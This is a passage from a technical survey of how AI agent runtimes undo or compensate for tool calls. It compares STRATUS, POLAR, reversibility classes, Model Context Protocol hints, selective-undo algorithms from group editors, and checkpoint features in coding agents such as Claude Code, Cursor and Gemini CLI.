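Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four planning problems, alongside Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1. In one, friends are travelling to a wedding when, at 1 pm, an accident near the airport triples travel times there. DeepSeek R1's revised plan sent a driver to the airport at 1 pm, although that driver had already arrived at 12:40 under the original schedule. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, yet they also call o1's plan feasible. They compare individual schedules and give no success rates. The tests support keeping a record of past actions outside the model's context, but they are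 weak evidence about compensation, because no agent had to cancel a real booking.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) relies on a numerical measure instead of written rules. Its agents repair failures in cloud services without waiting for an engineer. Separate agents detect the failure, diagnose it, repair it and, if necessary, undo the repair.

1. The system records the current state and prevents any other agent from making changes.
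2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands. For each change, the system adds the command and the state needed to reverse it to a stack.
3. The system calculates how severe the failure now is, as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines.
4. If the severity is no higher than before the repair, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent works through the stack from the latest change backwards.

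In one of their examples, the severity goes from 12 to 18 during a repair and ends at 9, so the system keeps the changes. In another, a faulty software image raises it from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. If undo works perfectly and nobody else changes anything, the severity between repairs therefore never exceeds its starting level. It can still rise above that level during a repair, and people using the service may notice.

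To make undo dependable, STRATUS rejects actions that have no undo operator or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Cloud platforms such as Kubernetes also make undo easier because they accept a description of the desired state and work towards it. Returning to an earlier state mostly means giving the platform the earlier description. The undo agent follows a fixed procedure, and Chen and colleagues concede that it is arguably not intelligent.

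STRATUS, tested with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, fixed failures at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents on two benchmarks. Chen and colleagues think the ability to undo a failed repair and try another was key to this result. But the ratio compares whole systems, so it does not measure how much undo alone contributed. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, lists rollback of agents' actions among practices supported mainly by evidence from code repositories and test environments.

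STRATUS can reverse actions without a person because cloud monitoring detects many failures. A shared budget normally has no comparable monitoring, so the wrong total would set off no alert, the severity would stay at zero, and the system would keep the change. Chen and colleagues also note that perfect undo is hard to achieve for an application's own data and for interactions with the outside world, which is where much office work takes place.

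### Looking for a way back before the call

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, try to work out a reversal before the agent acts, and refuse the call if they can't find a good enough one. Someone who knows the tools first writes down how to reverse each of them, using five types of relation:

- another tool exactly reverses the effect
- the tool is reversible while a stated condition holds
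- another tool compensates for the effect at some loss, such as a fee
- the tool irreversibly uses something up
- the tool has an effect outside the system

When an agent proposes a change, POLAR searches these relations for a sequence of reversing steps and checks any conditions against the current data. The first two types score between 0 and 1, according to the author's confidence in the relation. A compensation scores its confidence multiplied by (1 − loss), and the last two types score 0. The whole sequence scores no more than its weakest step:

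*score of the sequence = lowest score of any step in it*

POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. A compensation with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81 and passes. If the loss is 0.2, the score drops to 0.72 and POLAR refuses the call. POLAR never carries out the sequence, which Kang and colleagues describe as a hypothesis rather than proof that recovery would succeed.

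POLAR was tested on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Six models attempted 150 runs in each setting. POLAR raised the average task score in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and setting. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points, with Llama 3.1 8B rising from 0.291 to 0.473. The two strongest models did worse on those tasks, and in the shop gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. With that model, POLAR blocked 150 attempts to process returns of delivered goods, which customers may legitimately request.

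Even the gains may have little to do with finding reversals. In separate runs with Qwen3 8B on the airline tasks, the full version of POLAR gained 0.080 points, while a version that accepted only exact inverses gained 0.087. The airline's tools had no recorded exact inverses, so the second version refused nearly every change. A weak agent may do better when it makes fewer changes. Kang and colleagues also point out that task scores do not measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

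In the shared project, a gate like this would probably block the email that the team wanted and allow call 1, because a number in a cell is easy to change back. Reversibility is a poor guide to whether an action is correct, but a better guide to how much care it needs beforehand.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi make that decision more simply by classifying each tool in advance. They labelled 536 tools from 20 servers, programs that provide tools to agents.

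| Class | Meaning | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | 333 | Reading the budget |
| R1, restorable | The prior state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | 18 | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee |
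| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Removing a colleague's access to the folder |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | 115 | Emailing a private file to a stranger |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 are in R4 and only 49 are in R1 or R2. These are counts of tools, so they do not show how often agents make irreversible calls.

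Disclosure falls in class R4 even if the sender can later delete the stored message. This is stricter than Garcia-Molina and Salem's view of letters. A second letter may well correct a wrong figure, but it can't undo the leak of a secret, so the right class depends on what was wrong with the message.

Arguments can change a call's class, and calls that the classifier doesn't recognise go into R4. A runtime can move some calls into R1 by saving the prior state, as a command object does. The runtime must confirm that it has the copy before the call runs, or the call keeps its original class. Saving a copy never lowers the class of a disclosure.

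Waghmare and Sufi also tested some inverses on small databases and code repositories, and several were inexact even when nobody else had changed the data. In the database SQLite, removing a newly created table restored the original state, except that an extra internal table remained if the new table used automatic numbering. Git's usual way of undoing a commit (a saved set of changes) worked for ordinary commits but lost the markers of a merge in progress. Another tool made its database changes permanent before it replied, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel, but writing back the values saved before the call restored the data.

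### Why protocol hints cannot express compensation

A runtime needs some way to learn what a tool does. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside programs, which lets a server describe each tool with hints. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post sets out four of them and the values that apply when a server does not specify any:

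- **Read-only:** the tool changes nothing. The default is no.
- **Destructive:** the tool may delete or overwrite things, as opposed to only adding them. The default is yes.
- **Idempotent:** repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. The default is no.
- **Open-world:** the tool deals with outside parties, such as websites. The default is yes.

Each hint is a yes-or-no value about the call's own effect. To describe a compensation, a server would also have to specify another tool, its cost, its deadline and who may use it. Model Context Protocol's *Variable ToolAnnotationsSchema* has no fields for this information, so a refundable hotel booking and a non-refundable one would have the same hints.

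The destructive hint is also easy to misread as a warning that an action is irreversible. Overwriting a file is destructive, but restoring a saved copy can reverse it. Sending an email can't be undone, but it only adds a message, so a runtime that required approval only for destructive tools could send it without approval.

Waghmare and Sufi measured how much the hints leave out by translating them into their own classes. Read-only tools became R0, and all other open-world tools became R4. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 and non-destructive tools became R1. The translated hints differed from Waghmare and Sufi's labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, or about a quarter. The hints were stricter for 85 tools and more lenient for 33. All 13 compensable tools differed because no combination of hints translates to R2. Ten tools labelled irreversible were marked read-only in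 their hints.

A hint may also be false. The Model Context Protocol reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* warns programmers never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server. The charter of a Model Context Protocol interest group mentions six proposals for changing the annotations, and the group's task is to assess whether the existing hints are adequate.

The 118 differences can't all be counted as errors in the hints, because the hints were compared with draft labels that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi, the only reviewer, examined a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft labels, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The sample deliberately included every tool in the two smallest classes, R1 and R2, so the match rate of about half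 doesn't apply to the whole collection.

Agreement was lowest for restorable tools, the class that matters most to undo. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, the review kept the label for only one and moved 15 to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible. Many disagreements were about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it, which often can't be determined from a tool's name and description. A runtime would do better to check these points for each call, along with whether it has saved the old value, than to rely on a fixed label for the tool.

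## Selective undo and later changes by others

In the shared project, selective undo would reverse only call 1, setting the budget total back to 400 and keeping the folder's new name, the second file and the colleague's edit. This is difficult because the program has to reverse the action in a state that later actions have changed.

People need selective undo fairly often even when they work alone. *A longitudinal study of programmers' backtracking* (Yoon and Myers, 2014) analysed 1,460 hours of code-editing logs from 21 people and found that they returned code to an earlier state 15,095 times, or about ten times an hour. Of these reversals, 9.5% were selective, meaning that the editor's ordinary undo command could not have performed them. Programmers made 34% of all the reversals by hand, deleting or retyping the code. These figures don't measure how well people would manage with a selective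 undo command.

Myers, Lai and colleagues (2015), in *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications*, interviewed nine Photoshop users, who mostly used layers in place of selective undo. If they expected to change their minds about a shape, they drew it on its own layer. When the researchers asked them to undo something that was not on a separate layer, they usually started over. Layers help only people who can predict what they will want to undo, which is hard to do for someone else's work, including an agent's.

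Mancini and colleagues consider selective undo particularly important in groups. But Yu (2016) found in *Introducing Selective Undo Features in a Collaborative Editor* that collaborative editing still had no practical support for it after nearly three decades of research.

### Why a stored inverse can fail

An inverse exactly reverses an action only in the state that action left. Prakash and Knister use a circle of radius 6 to show what can go wrong later. One action doubles the radius to 12, and another then sets it to 4. The program stores "halve the radius" as the inverse of the first action and "set the radius to 12" as the inverse of the second.

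- If the user undoes only the doubling, the program halves 4 and gets 2, a size the circle never had.
- If the user undoes the doubling and then the setting, the radius goes from 4 to 2 to 12.
- If the user undoes the setting and then the doubling, it goes from 4 to 12 to 6.

Only the last order brings back the original circle. The right result of undoing the doubling alone is less obvious. *Baseline* (2025), which describes a system for versioning data, uses the common test that the result should be the same as if the action had never occurred but all the later ones had. Without the doubling, the circle would have had radius 6 until someone set it to 4, so it would still end up with radius 4, and undoing the doubling should change nothing. *Baseline* gives the same answer for any value that a later write has replaced.

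An inverse can also act in the wrong place. Suppose a document contains "abcd". One user inserts "x" at position 4, giving "abcxd", and another then inserts "y" at position 1, giving "yabcxd". The stored inverse of the first insertion is "delete the character at position 4". But "x" has moved to position 5, so this inverse would delete "c" instead.

In both examples the program can run the inverse without error. An agent runtime that stored "delete row 4" to undo inserting a spreadsheet row would have the same problem once a colleague inserted a row above it, because the command would then delete the wrong row.

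### Shifting the inverse past later actions

Prakash and Knister's solution, which they built into DistEdit, a toolkit for group text editors, computes the right inverse for the present state. The application has to supply three functions. *Inverse* returns the action that reverses a given one. *Conflict* tests whether two neighbouring actions depend on their order. *Transpose* takes two independent actions and rewrites them so that they give the same result in the opposite order.

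1. The program tags each action in the history with its author and time. When Ann presses undo, the program searches backwards for her latest action.
2. It tests whether this action conflicts with the one that follows it.
3. If they don't conflict, it uses Transpose to move Ann's action past the other one, and repeats the test with the next action.
4. If they do conflict, it checks whether someone has already undone the later action. If so, it ignores that action and its undo. If not, it refuses Ann's request and reports the conflict.
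5. When Ann's action has reached the end, the program runs the inverse of the rewritten action and adds it to the history, as history undo does.

The program shifts the actions on a temporary copy, so nobody sees their work disappear and return. In the text example, the two insertions are independent. In the opposite order, they would be "insert y at 1" and "insert x at 5". The inverse of "insert x at 5" is "delete the character at position 5", which removes "x".

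For the circle, the algorithm blocks undoing the doubling because both actions change the same shape. The user must first undo the action that set the radius. This is less helpful than leaving the radius at 4, as *Baseline*'s rule would, but it never produces a circle of radius 2.

Prakash and Knister prove that, if the three functions meet certain conditions, undo always gives a result equivalent to a history without the undone actions. Such functions were hard to write. Their first version treated changes to neighbouring characters as conflicts. If Ann deleted a passage letter by letter and Bob then typed something directly after it, she could not recover any of it, because Bob's text blocked the undo of her last deletion, which blocked the one before, and so on. When Prakash and Knister relaxed the conflict test, a user who deleted "b" and "c" from "abcd" and undid both deletions could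 get "acbd". They solved this by storing with each change a marker that fixed its place relative to other changes at the same position.

Agent runtime developers would face a similar choice about how strict to make the conflict test. A test that is too strict blocks reversals that users can see are harmless, while one that is too loose can let a reversal corrupt a file without warning.

### Applying the inverse to the present state

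Berlage (1994), in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects*, proposed a simpler method. The program applies the reverse of the user's chosen command to the current state, if that still makes sense there. For example, it could not restore the colour of a shape that someone has since deleted. The method uses only the command and the current state, regardless of what happened in between. Berlage argues that users find this more natural.

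Prakash and Knister devised the circle example as an objection to systems of this sort, including one that Berlage had worked on. Halving a radius makes sense in any state that contains the circle, so a check of this kind would allow the result of 2. The method is safer if commands store old values instead of operations such as "halve", but restoring an old value can still overwrite a newer one that somebody wants to keep.

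Direct selective undo, however, has a large advantage for agents because it doesn't need a record of later changes. Prakash and Knister's algorithm does, since it shifts the inverse of the undone action past each of them. When a colleague edits the budget in another program, an agent runtime has no such record and must decide from the present state.

### Reversing call 1 in the shared project

Suppose the user knows that call 1 entered the wrong total, and the runtime can detect what happened afterwards. The next table shows how each later action, including some possible edits by the colleague, affects the reversal.

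| Later action | Effect on the reversal of call 1 | Possible reliance on the wrong total |
|---|---|---|
| Call 2 renames the folder | The file has a new path | None |
| Call 3 deletes a draft | None | None |
| Call 4 emails a link | None | The message may quote the total |
| Call 5 edits the second file | None | The new passage may use the total |
| The colleague changes another line of the budget | None | They may have adjusted the line to fit 450 |
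| The colleague inserts a row above the total | The total is one row lower | None |
| The colleague changes the total itself | Conflict | They may have corrected the mistake already |

The renamed folder is easy to handle if the runtime refers to the file by a permanent identifier instead of its path. Prakash and Knister point out that drawing programs rarely have to adjust an action when they reorder it, because they can identify each shape directly, whereas positions in a text keep moving. Similarly, a label for the total's cell would let the runtime find it after someone inserts a row.

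To avoid overwriting the colleague's edit, the runtime should change only the cell containing the total, and set it back to 400 only if it is still 450. If the colleague has changed it to 475, the runtime leaves the cell unchanged and can report the conflict.

Waghmare and Sufi used a conditional write of this kind to restore saved values in SQLite. It also worked in both trials where another row had changed in the meantime. When the same row had changed, no row matched the condition, so the newer value remained.

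This handles the second column of the table but not the third. If the colleague cut the travel budget to fit 450, the conditional write still succeeds and leaves that cut in place.

### Recovery tests with later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested three ways to reverse an agent's edit to a text file. The first restored the whole file from a saved copy. The second, a guard, restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it and now. It undoes the agent's changes and keeps later changes by others, as long as the two don't overlap. Like Berlage's method, it needs no record of others' individual actions.

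They ran each method on four versions of a text, which differed in character set and line endings.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Whole-file restore | Guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored the file, 4 of 4 | Restored the file, 4 of 4 | Restored the file, 4 of 4 |
| Someone edited a separate paragraph | Erased the later edit, 4 of 4 | Deferred, 4 of 4 | Removed only the agent's edit, 4 of 4 |
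| Someone edited the same line | Erased the later edit, 4 of 4 | Deferred, 4 of 4 | Deferred, 4 of 4 |

"Deferred" means that the method left the file unchanged, so the mistake remained and someone had to decide what to do. In another scenario, the saved copy was unavailable and the system withheld the agent's edit from the start.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OPENDEV, a coding agent whose undo command compares the current files with a saved version and restores each changed file in full. If the user had edited one of those files since that version was saved, the undo would presumably remove that edit along with the agent's changes.

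In Waghmare and Sufi's test with git, an agent made a commit and a contributor then added another. The undo command picked its target by position, so it moved the branch back one commit. This removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file remained on disk. This is global undo in the sense of the Alison and Brian puzzle. When a guard first checked which commit was latest, it deferred instead. Git's revert command avoids this error because the user names the commit to cancel.

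The failure in their SQLite table case is harder to detect. An agent created a table, and someone later inserted a row into it. Deleting the table also deleted the row, which returned the database to its exact original state. This would pass as a perfect recovery in a test that compared only the states before the agent's action and after the undo. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test has to check separately that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work remains.

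They chose these cases to expose particular weaknesses and made the later changes one at a time, never during a reversal. The results therefore show how each method behaves in a given situation, but not how often users of agents would encounter that situation.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison using agents that modify their own runtime, for instance by changing a setting or adding a tool. In each of 300 tasks, the system had to undo one change while keeping a later one. Restoring a full copy of the runtime's state failed every time because it always removes the later change too. Saving and restoring only the values that the earlier change had touched succeeded in all 300 tasks when the later change was in a different part of the runtime, but in only 159 when both changes affected the same part, such as a single ordered list of components.

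Sah and colleagues' own method, in which a language model writes a recovery program for each change, succeeded in 243 and 131 tasks. It never worked where the simpler method failed. They intend it for changes that a program can't reverse by restoring saved values, but this comparison did not test such changes. For ordinary edits, the result favours saving the few values that a call is about to change.

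### Choosing the action to undo

Undo from shared editors fits agents better than undo from single-user programs because it allows for more than one actor. The runtime can, without human help, tag each call with its author, adjust the inverse, test for overlapping changes and refuse an unsafe reversal. But every algorithm so far starts after someone has chosen the action to undo.

An author tag is enough only when the mistake is that author's latest action. In the shared project, it would select call 5 rather than call 1. Prakash and Knister also let users select a region of the document and undo the latest change there. This could work well with an agent, because a user who notices a wrong number may not know which call produced it. The user could select the cell and let the runtime find call 1. Myers and colleagues interviewed Photoshop users, and most thought it would be useful to see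 which actions had contributed to a selected part of a picture. Few saw a need to search for past commands by name.

Zhou and Imamiya similarly keep a separate history for each object in a drawing. A separate history for the budget file would contain only call 1 and the colleague's edit, a much shorter list to inspect. But their undo runs backwards within each history, so it would reach the colleague's edit before call 1.

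The action a user selects to undo also has to stay selected while others keep working. *A General Multi-User Undo/Redo Model* (Choudhary and Dewan, 1995) gives an example in which two people are editing a budget. One decides to undo an accidental change to the total, but the other issues two more commands first, so undo would now reverse the wrong command. Choudhary and Dewan's system lets the user mark the command in advance, and undo then applies to it whatever happens next. Marking matters more with an agent, which may make several calls while a person is still reading the list of actions.

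Choudhary and Dewan also hold that users should be able to undo one another's commands, but they leave open how this right should depend on a person's access to the data. The same question arises if the colleague is the first to notice that the total is wrong. The colleague may have permission to edit the budget but no access to the agent's runtime, where the old value is stored. They can still type 400, but the agent would have no record of it.

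When DistEdit finds a conflict, it notifies the user, skips the action and lets them move on to the next older one. Prakash and Knister found this acceptable in practice and expected conflicts to be rare, because people using a group editor usually work on different parts of a document. Agents often return to the same file and build on their own earlier changes, so their conflicts may be more common. Skipping to an older action would also be risky, since that action may have been correct. As an alternative, Prakash and Knister suggest that the program offer to undo the conflicting actions too, and show the user the effect before doing so.

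### When later steps relied on the mistake

A conflict test usually checks for changes to the same place, but an action can also depend on something its author only read. Prakash and Knister describe one person who changes the abstract of a paper and another who reads the new abstract and then edits a different section. They would still let the first person undo the change, following Abowd and Dix's principle that a system should not block an undo if the user could get the same effect by ordinary editing. Experience with DistEdit supported this.

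The principle is sensible for writers, who can reread the paper and judge whether the other section still makes sense. It gives less protection with an agent, which chooses each call based on earlier results. Suppose the agent read the total of 450 and therefore used call 5 to write in the second file that the project was 50 over budget. No change overlaps with call 1, so the runtime would restore 400 and leave the false sentence in place.

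People have inconsistent expectations about what should happen to such later steps. Myers and colleagues showed nine participants a picture in which someone had drawn a star and copied it. If the artist then undid the drawing of the original star, all nine thought the copies should stay. But if the artist had recoloured the original before copying it and then undid the recolouring, eight expected the copies to change colour too. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most participants said their preference would depend on the situation. A runtime with one fixed rule for dependent calls would therefore sometimes do the wrong thing.

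*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed agent runs, uses the simplest rule, treating each step as dependent on all the steps before it. Changing one step therefore means rerunning every later one. This catches every dependent step within the run, but in the shared project it would repeat the renaming and resend the email even if neither call had used the changed number.

A more selective approach records what each step used. Zhao, Brun and Osterweil (2013), in *Supporting Process Undo and Redo in Software Engineering Decision Making*, proposed this for software engineers who want to redo an early task without losing most of the work done since. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, apply a similar idea to agents that keep memories between sessions. Their method starts from a memory that somebody has already identified as false:

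1. The runtime has recorded which memories, claims and tool results each step cited, and the method follows these links forward from the false memory. A step does not count as affected merely because it came later.
2. The method keeps an affected step if it also cites a source that the false memory did not influence.
3. It deletes the false memory, deactivates memories derived from it where it can identify them, and marks the remaining affected steps as invalid.
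4. It runs again only the invalid steps that the final answer needs.

In 150 test cases involving shopping, travel and customer service, Wang and colleagues' method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, which relied on a language model's judgement. Their method also used 41.8% fewer model calls and kept every sound memory. But the failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. On 50 further cases adapted from another benchmark, their method recovered from the failure in 68.0%, compared with 54.0% for the next best method, and the failure came back in 5.9%.

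Recurrence may be higher partly because the method reruns less and its test for independent support is lenient. If a plan sets a destination and a budget, one unaffected source is enough to keep the whole plan, even if it supports only the destination. The method also can't find a dependence that the runtime did not record. It repairs only the agent's memories and records of its steps, not irreversible effects outside the agent.

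The agent's own context needs correcting too. *Revisable by Design* observes that the runtime can always return an agent's beliefs to an earlier point by truncating its context. That works when the user wants to undo everything after that point. If the user undoes only call 1, truncating the context before it would also remove the agent's knowledge of the four later calls, which still stand. It would be better to add a note that the total is now 400 and that the earlier value was wrong.

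Something still has to identify call 1 as the mistake, and Wang and colleagues leave that to a separate detector. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent more of the decision through a tool it can call when it comes to believe that its current approach rests on a wrong assumption. The agent supplies a reason but does not name an action, and the tool returns it to an earlier state instead of removing one step. This helps an agent that has noticed its error, but one that still believes the total should be 450 has no reason to call the tool.

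For call 5, when the user says that the total should be 400, the runtime could use its recorded links to find the sentence about being 50 over budget. The agent could then propose a new sentence and leave the rest of its edit alone. But the runtime has no record of why the colleague changed the travel figure. Some drawing programs that Myers and colleagues survey automatically undo dependent actions, and users in earlier studies could predict the result. Automatically undoing the colleague's edit would mean guessing at their reasons, so the runtime should show them the corrected total and ask whether to keep the edit.

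## Snapshots and checkpoints

A snapshot is a copy of the state that a program saves before an action and restores if something goes wrong. The program doesn't need a record of what the action did or a procedure for reversing it. Restoring a snapshot also replaces the current state, whereas an inverse has to work on the state that later actions have left.

### Copying the state first

Programmers often implement snapshots with the memento pattern, which separates making a copy from storing it. A spreadsheet, for example, copies its contents into a memento, an object that only the spreadsheet can read. The undo list stores the memento and returns it to the spreadsheet when the user presses undo. Because the list doesn't need to read mementos, it can hold them from both a spreadsheet and a drawing program, and only those programs need code to copy and restore their contents.

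Version control applies snapshots to a whole project. Each git commit records the contents of every file that git tracks, so a programmer can restore that version no matter which program changed the files afterwards. Git saves space by storing identical content only once.

| | Command objects | Snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Programming work | An undo method for each kind of action | One way to copy the state and one to restore it |
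| Storage | Usually only what the action changed | Everything in the copied area, less any repeated content |
| Coverage | Actions that have an undo method | Any change inside the copied area |
| Typical failure | The reversal no longer fits the present state | The restore misses changes outside the copied area and erases later work inside it |

A command object makes the change to the budget total reversible by storing the number 400, while a snapshot stores the whole file. But the snapshot would also help if an agent ran a script that rewrote every cell and nobody had written an undo method for it.

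### Checkpoints in four coding agents

Most coding agents now take snapshots automatically and call them checkpoints. Claude Code saves one before each user prompt, according to Anthropic's documentation. Cursor saves one at every prompt that leads the agent to change code, according to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3*. Gemini CLI divides the work more finely, saving the project each time the user approves a tool that changes files, according to Google's *Checkpointing*. In the code editor VS Code, the user can restore all the files to their state at a chosen point in the chat, or edit an old request. Microsoft's *Revert changes with checkpoints and editing requests* explains that editing a request reverts its changes and those of every later request, then sends the new wording to the agent.

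| Product | When it saves | What a restore brings back | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each user prompt | Files, conversation or both | Files changed by shell commands, most subagents' edits, most changes from outside the session |
| Cursor | At each prompt that leads to code changes | Files and, at least in 2025, the chat | Manual edits; cloud agents have no restore button |
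| Gemini CLI (off by default) | Before each approved file-changing tool call | All project files and the conversation | Anything outside the project |
| VS Code | At points in the chat | Files | Effects other than file changes |

None of the four can recall an email or repair a remote database, since neither is a file in the project.

The timing of the saves determines how much good work a restore removes. In the shared project, one prompt led to all five calls, so Claude Code would have only one checkpoint, taken before call 1. Gemini CLI would have a checkpoint for each file-changing call. After a restore, Gemini CLI proposes the original call again, so the user can run it, change it or ignore it.

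Claude Code's checkpoints don't capture file changes made by shell commands, which is probably the easiest gap to overlook. An editing tool specifies the file it will change, so the runtime can copy that file first. A shell command may change any number of files, and they are hard to identify in advance. If an agent has worked only through shell commands since a checkpoint, Claude Code has captured no file edits, and its menu offers to restore the conversation but not the code. If the user accepts, the changes stay in the files but the agent has no memory of them.

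Another coding agent, Cline, closes much of this gap by saving the project files after every command as well as every edit. Cline's *Checkpoints* tells users they can let the agent move fast instead of carefully reviewing each change, because the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero". That is reasonable for project files if the user soon notices the mistake, but a user who follows this advice looks at fewer changes and is less likely to notice it.

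A checkpoint can also miss work that an agent delegates to a subagent, a further agent it starts for part of a task. Anthropic warns that rewinding usually does not restore subagents' edits and advises users to revert them with git. In 2026, a Cursor user reported the same problem in *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*. The restore can leave a project partly in the old state and partly in the new. Claude Code does at least warn the user when it skips linked files, which it can't rewind, and shows how many it skipped.

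Checkpoints also expire. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. This is enough for someone who reviews the work the same afternoon, but not for someone who discovers a mistake in the next quarterly budget.

Users may regret restoring a checkpoint. Roo Code, a coding agent, asks for confirmation before it restores the files and the conversation together, because the user cannot undo this. Restoring only the files needs no confirmation. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes rollbacks that users can reverse by rolling forward to later checkpoints. Once users make new changes, those later checkpoints become a separate branch, much as in Vitter's tree of commands.

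### The agent's context and the world

*Revisable by Design* splits the state of an agent's run into two parts, and the choice between restoring files, conversation or both reflects this split. The epistemic state is the agent's context, including what it has read, done and concluded. The runtime can always cut this back to an earlier point, because it is only data. The world state is everything the agent's actions have changed outside its context. The runtime can restore only some of this, and a better model or a longer context window would not let it reverse a settled payment.

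The paper measures how much of a task's world state is at risk with a ratio:

*ρ = tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse ÷ all tools available for the task*

If an agent has four such tools and one for sending email, ρ is 0.8. The paper infers that a run of *n* actions will contain on average at least (1 − ρ) × *n* actions with an unavoidable cost. This holds only if the agent uses the risky tools at least in proportion to their share of the toolset, but an agent with one email tool may send no emails in a run or may send forty.

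Restoring one part without the other causes problems. Suppose the user of the shared project restores the files and the conversation to the moment before call 1, then asks the agent to tidy the folder again without touching the budget. The agent's context no longer contains call 4, so it emails the team a second time. It could learn the state of the files by rereading them, but it would learn about the first email only if it thought to check the sent mail.

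*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, warns of duplicate payments for the same reason. An agent rarely words a request exactly the same way twice, so the repeat looks like a new request to the outside service. If an agent gives a contractor access to a folder and the owner later withdraws it, an agent restored to the earlier point may also grant the access again. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any form of rollback.

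The survey's remedy is to record irreversible effects and replay the recorded result instead of sending the request again. The record has to be stored outside the snapshot, or the restore will remove it. Cutting back the context is safe only if the agent then learns about the external effects of the actions that were cut. For the shared project, the runtime could add a line to the restored context saying that the team has already received the link.

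A restore can also fail halfway. In July 2025, a Cursor user reported in *Rollback to checkpoint stop working?* that the restore button had cleared the recent chat but left the code unchanged. The agent would then plan its next edit from a conversation that no longer matched the files.

*Revisable by Design* tests a procedure that keeps the two parts in step when a user changes their mind during a task:

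1. Search the record from the start for the first action that conflicts with the new instruction and has no exact inverse.
2. Reverse or compensate for the actions from that point on, where possible.
3. Cut the context back to just before that action, and plan the rest from the present state of the world.

The experiments used simulated tools for planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. Each new instruction conflicted with something the agent had already done. For example, the user might ask for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had proposed an indoor dinner. A language model scored the outcomes from 1 to 5. With DeepSeek-V3, the procedure scored 3.07 and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run. Reversing everything and starting again scored 3.17, a difference within the margin of error, but discarded 11.41 steps. Carrying on without reversing anything scored 2.78.

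Going back therefore clearly saved work, but it improved quality only slightly over carrying on, and by just 0.03 points with GPT-4o mini. Even an agent that knew the new instruction from the start scored only 3.79, which means that much of the shortfall was unrelated to going back.

### Letting the agent ask to go back

Cutting the context back has a second cost, which is that the agent forgets why its attempt failed and may fail in the same way again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* restores both the environment and the context, but then gives the agent notes from the abandoned attempt. The runtime saves a checkpoint before every action, and recovery works as follows:

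1. The agent calls the rollback tool and gives a reason, or a scheduled review falls due after a few steps.
2. A reviewer, which is another call to the same language model, decides whether to go back. It may refuse if the action failed only because the agent was, say, in the wrong room.
3. A selector picks out the stretch of the run that probably contains the mistake, and then chooses the latest checkpoint in it that avoids the failure.
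4. The model records what the attempt revealed about the environment, how far it got and why it failed.
5. The runtime restores the checkpoint and puts the notes in the agent's prompt.

The notes must describe the abandoned attempt as a past event. After a restore, "the earlier attempt reached the workshop" is still true, but "the agent is in the workshop" may not be.

In one run, the agent had to put a soap bottle on a toilet in a simulated house but put a spray bottle there instead. It noticed the mistake and asked to go back, and the runtime returned it to a point before it had picked up the spray bottle. The notes listed what it had seen in the cabinets, so it searched a countertop next and found the soap.

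The paper tested the method on three benchmarks, which cover household tasks, simulated science experiments, and general questions that require web searches and files. It compared the method with an agent that had no recovery mechanism and with four other recovery or search methods. The figures are success rates averaged across the three benchmarks.

| Model | No recovery mechanism | Best of the four other methods | Rollback with notes |
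|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.20% | 43.91% | 47.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.86% | 58.06% | 69.43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.91% | 73.50% | 76.54% |

Each comparison used the same model for every role, so the gains did not come from a stronger reviewer. Rollbacks were rare, at about one per task in the science experiments. The method lost to a rival in only one of nine combinations of model and benchmark.

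Rollback and notes both contributed. On the science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 76.75% of the time with both, 70.48% with notes alone and 69.37% with rollback alone. The differences were much smaller for the weakest model, Qwen3-14B, which scored 36.67% with both, 33.95% with notes alone and 35.42% with rollback alone. The scheduled reviews also seem to have helped, since DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell to 73.43% when reviews happened only at the agent's request.

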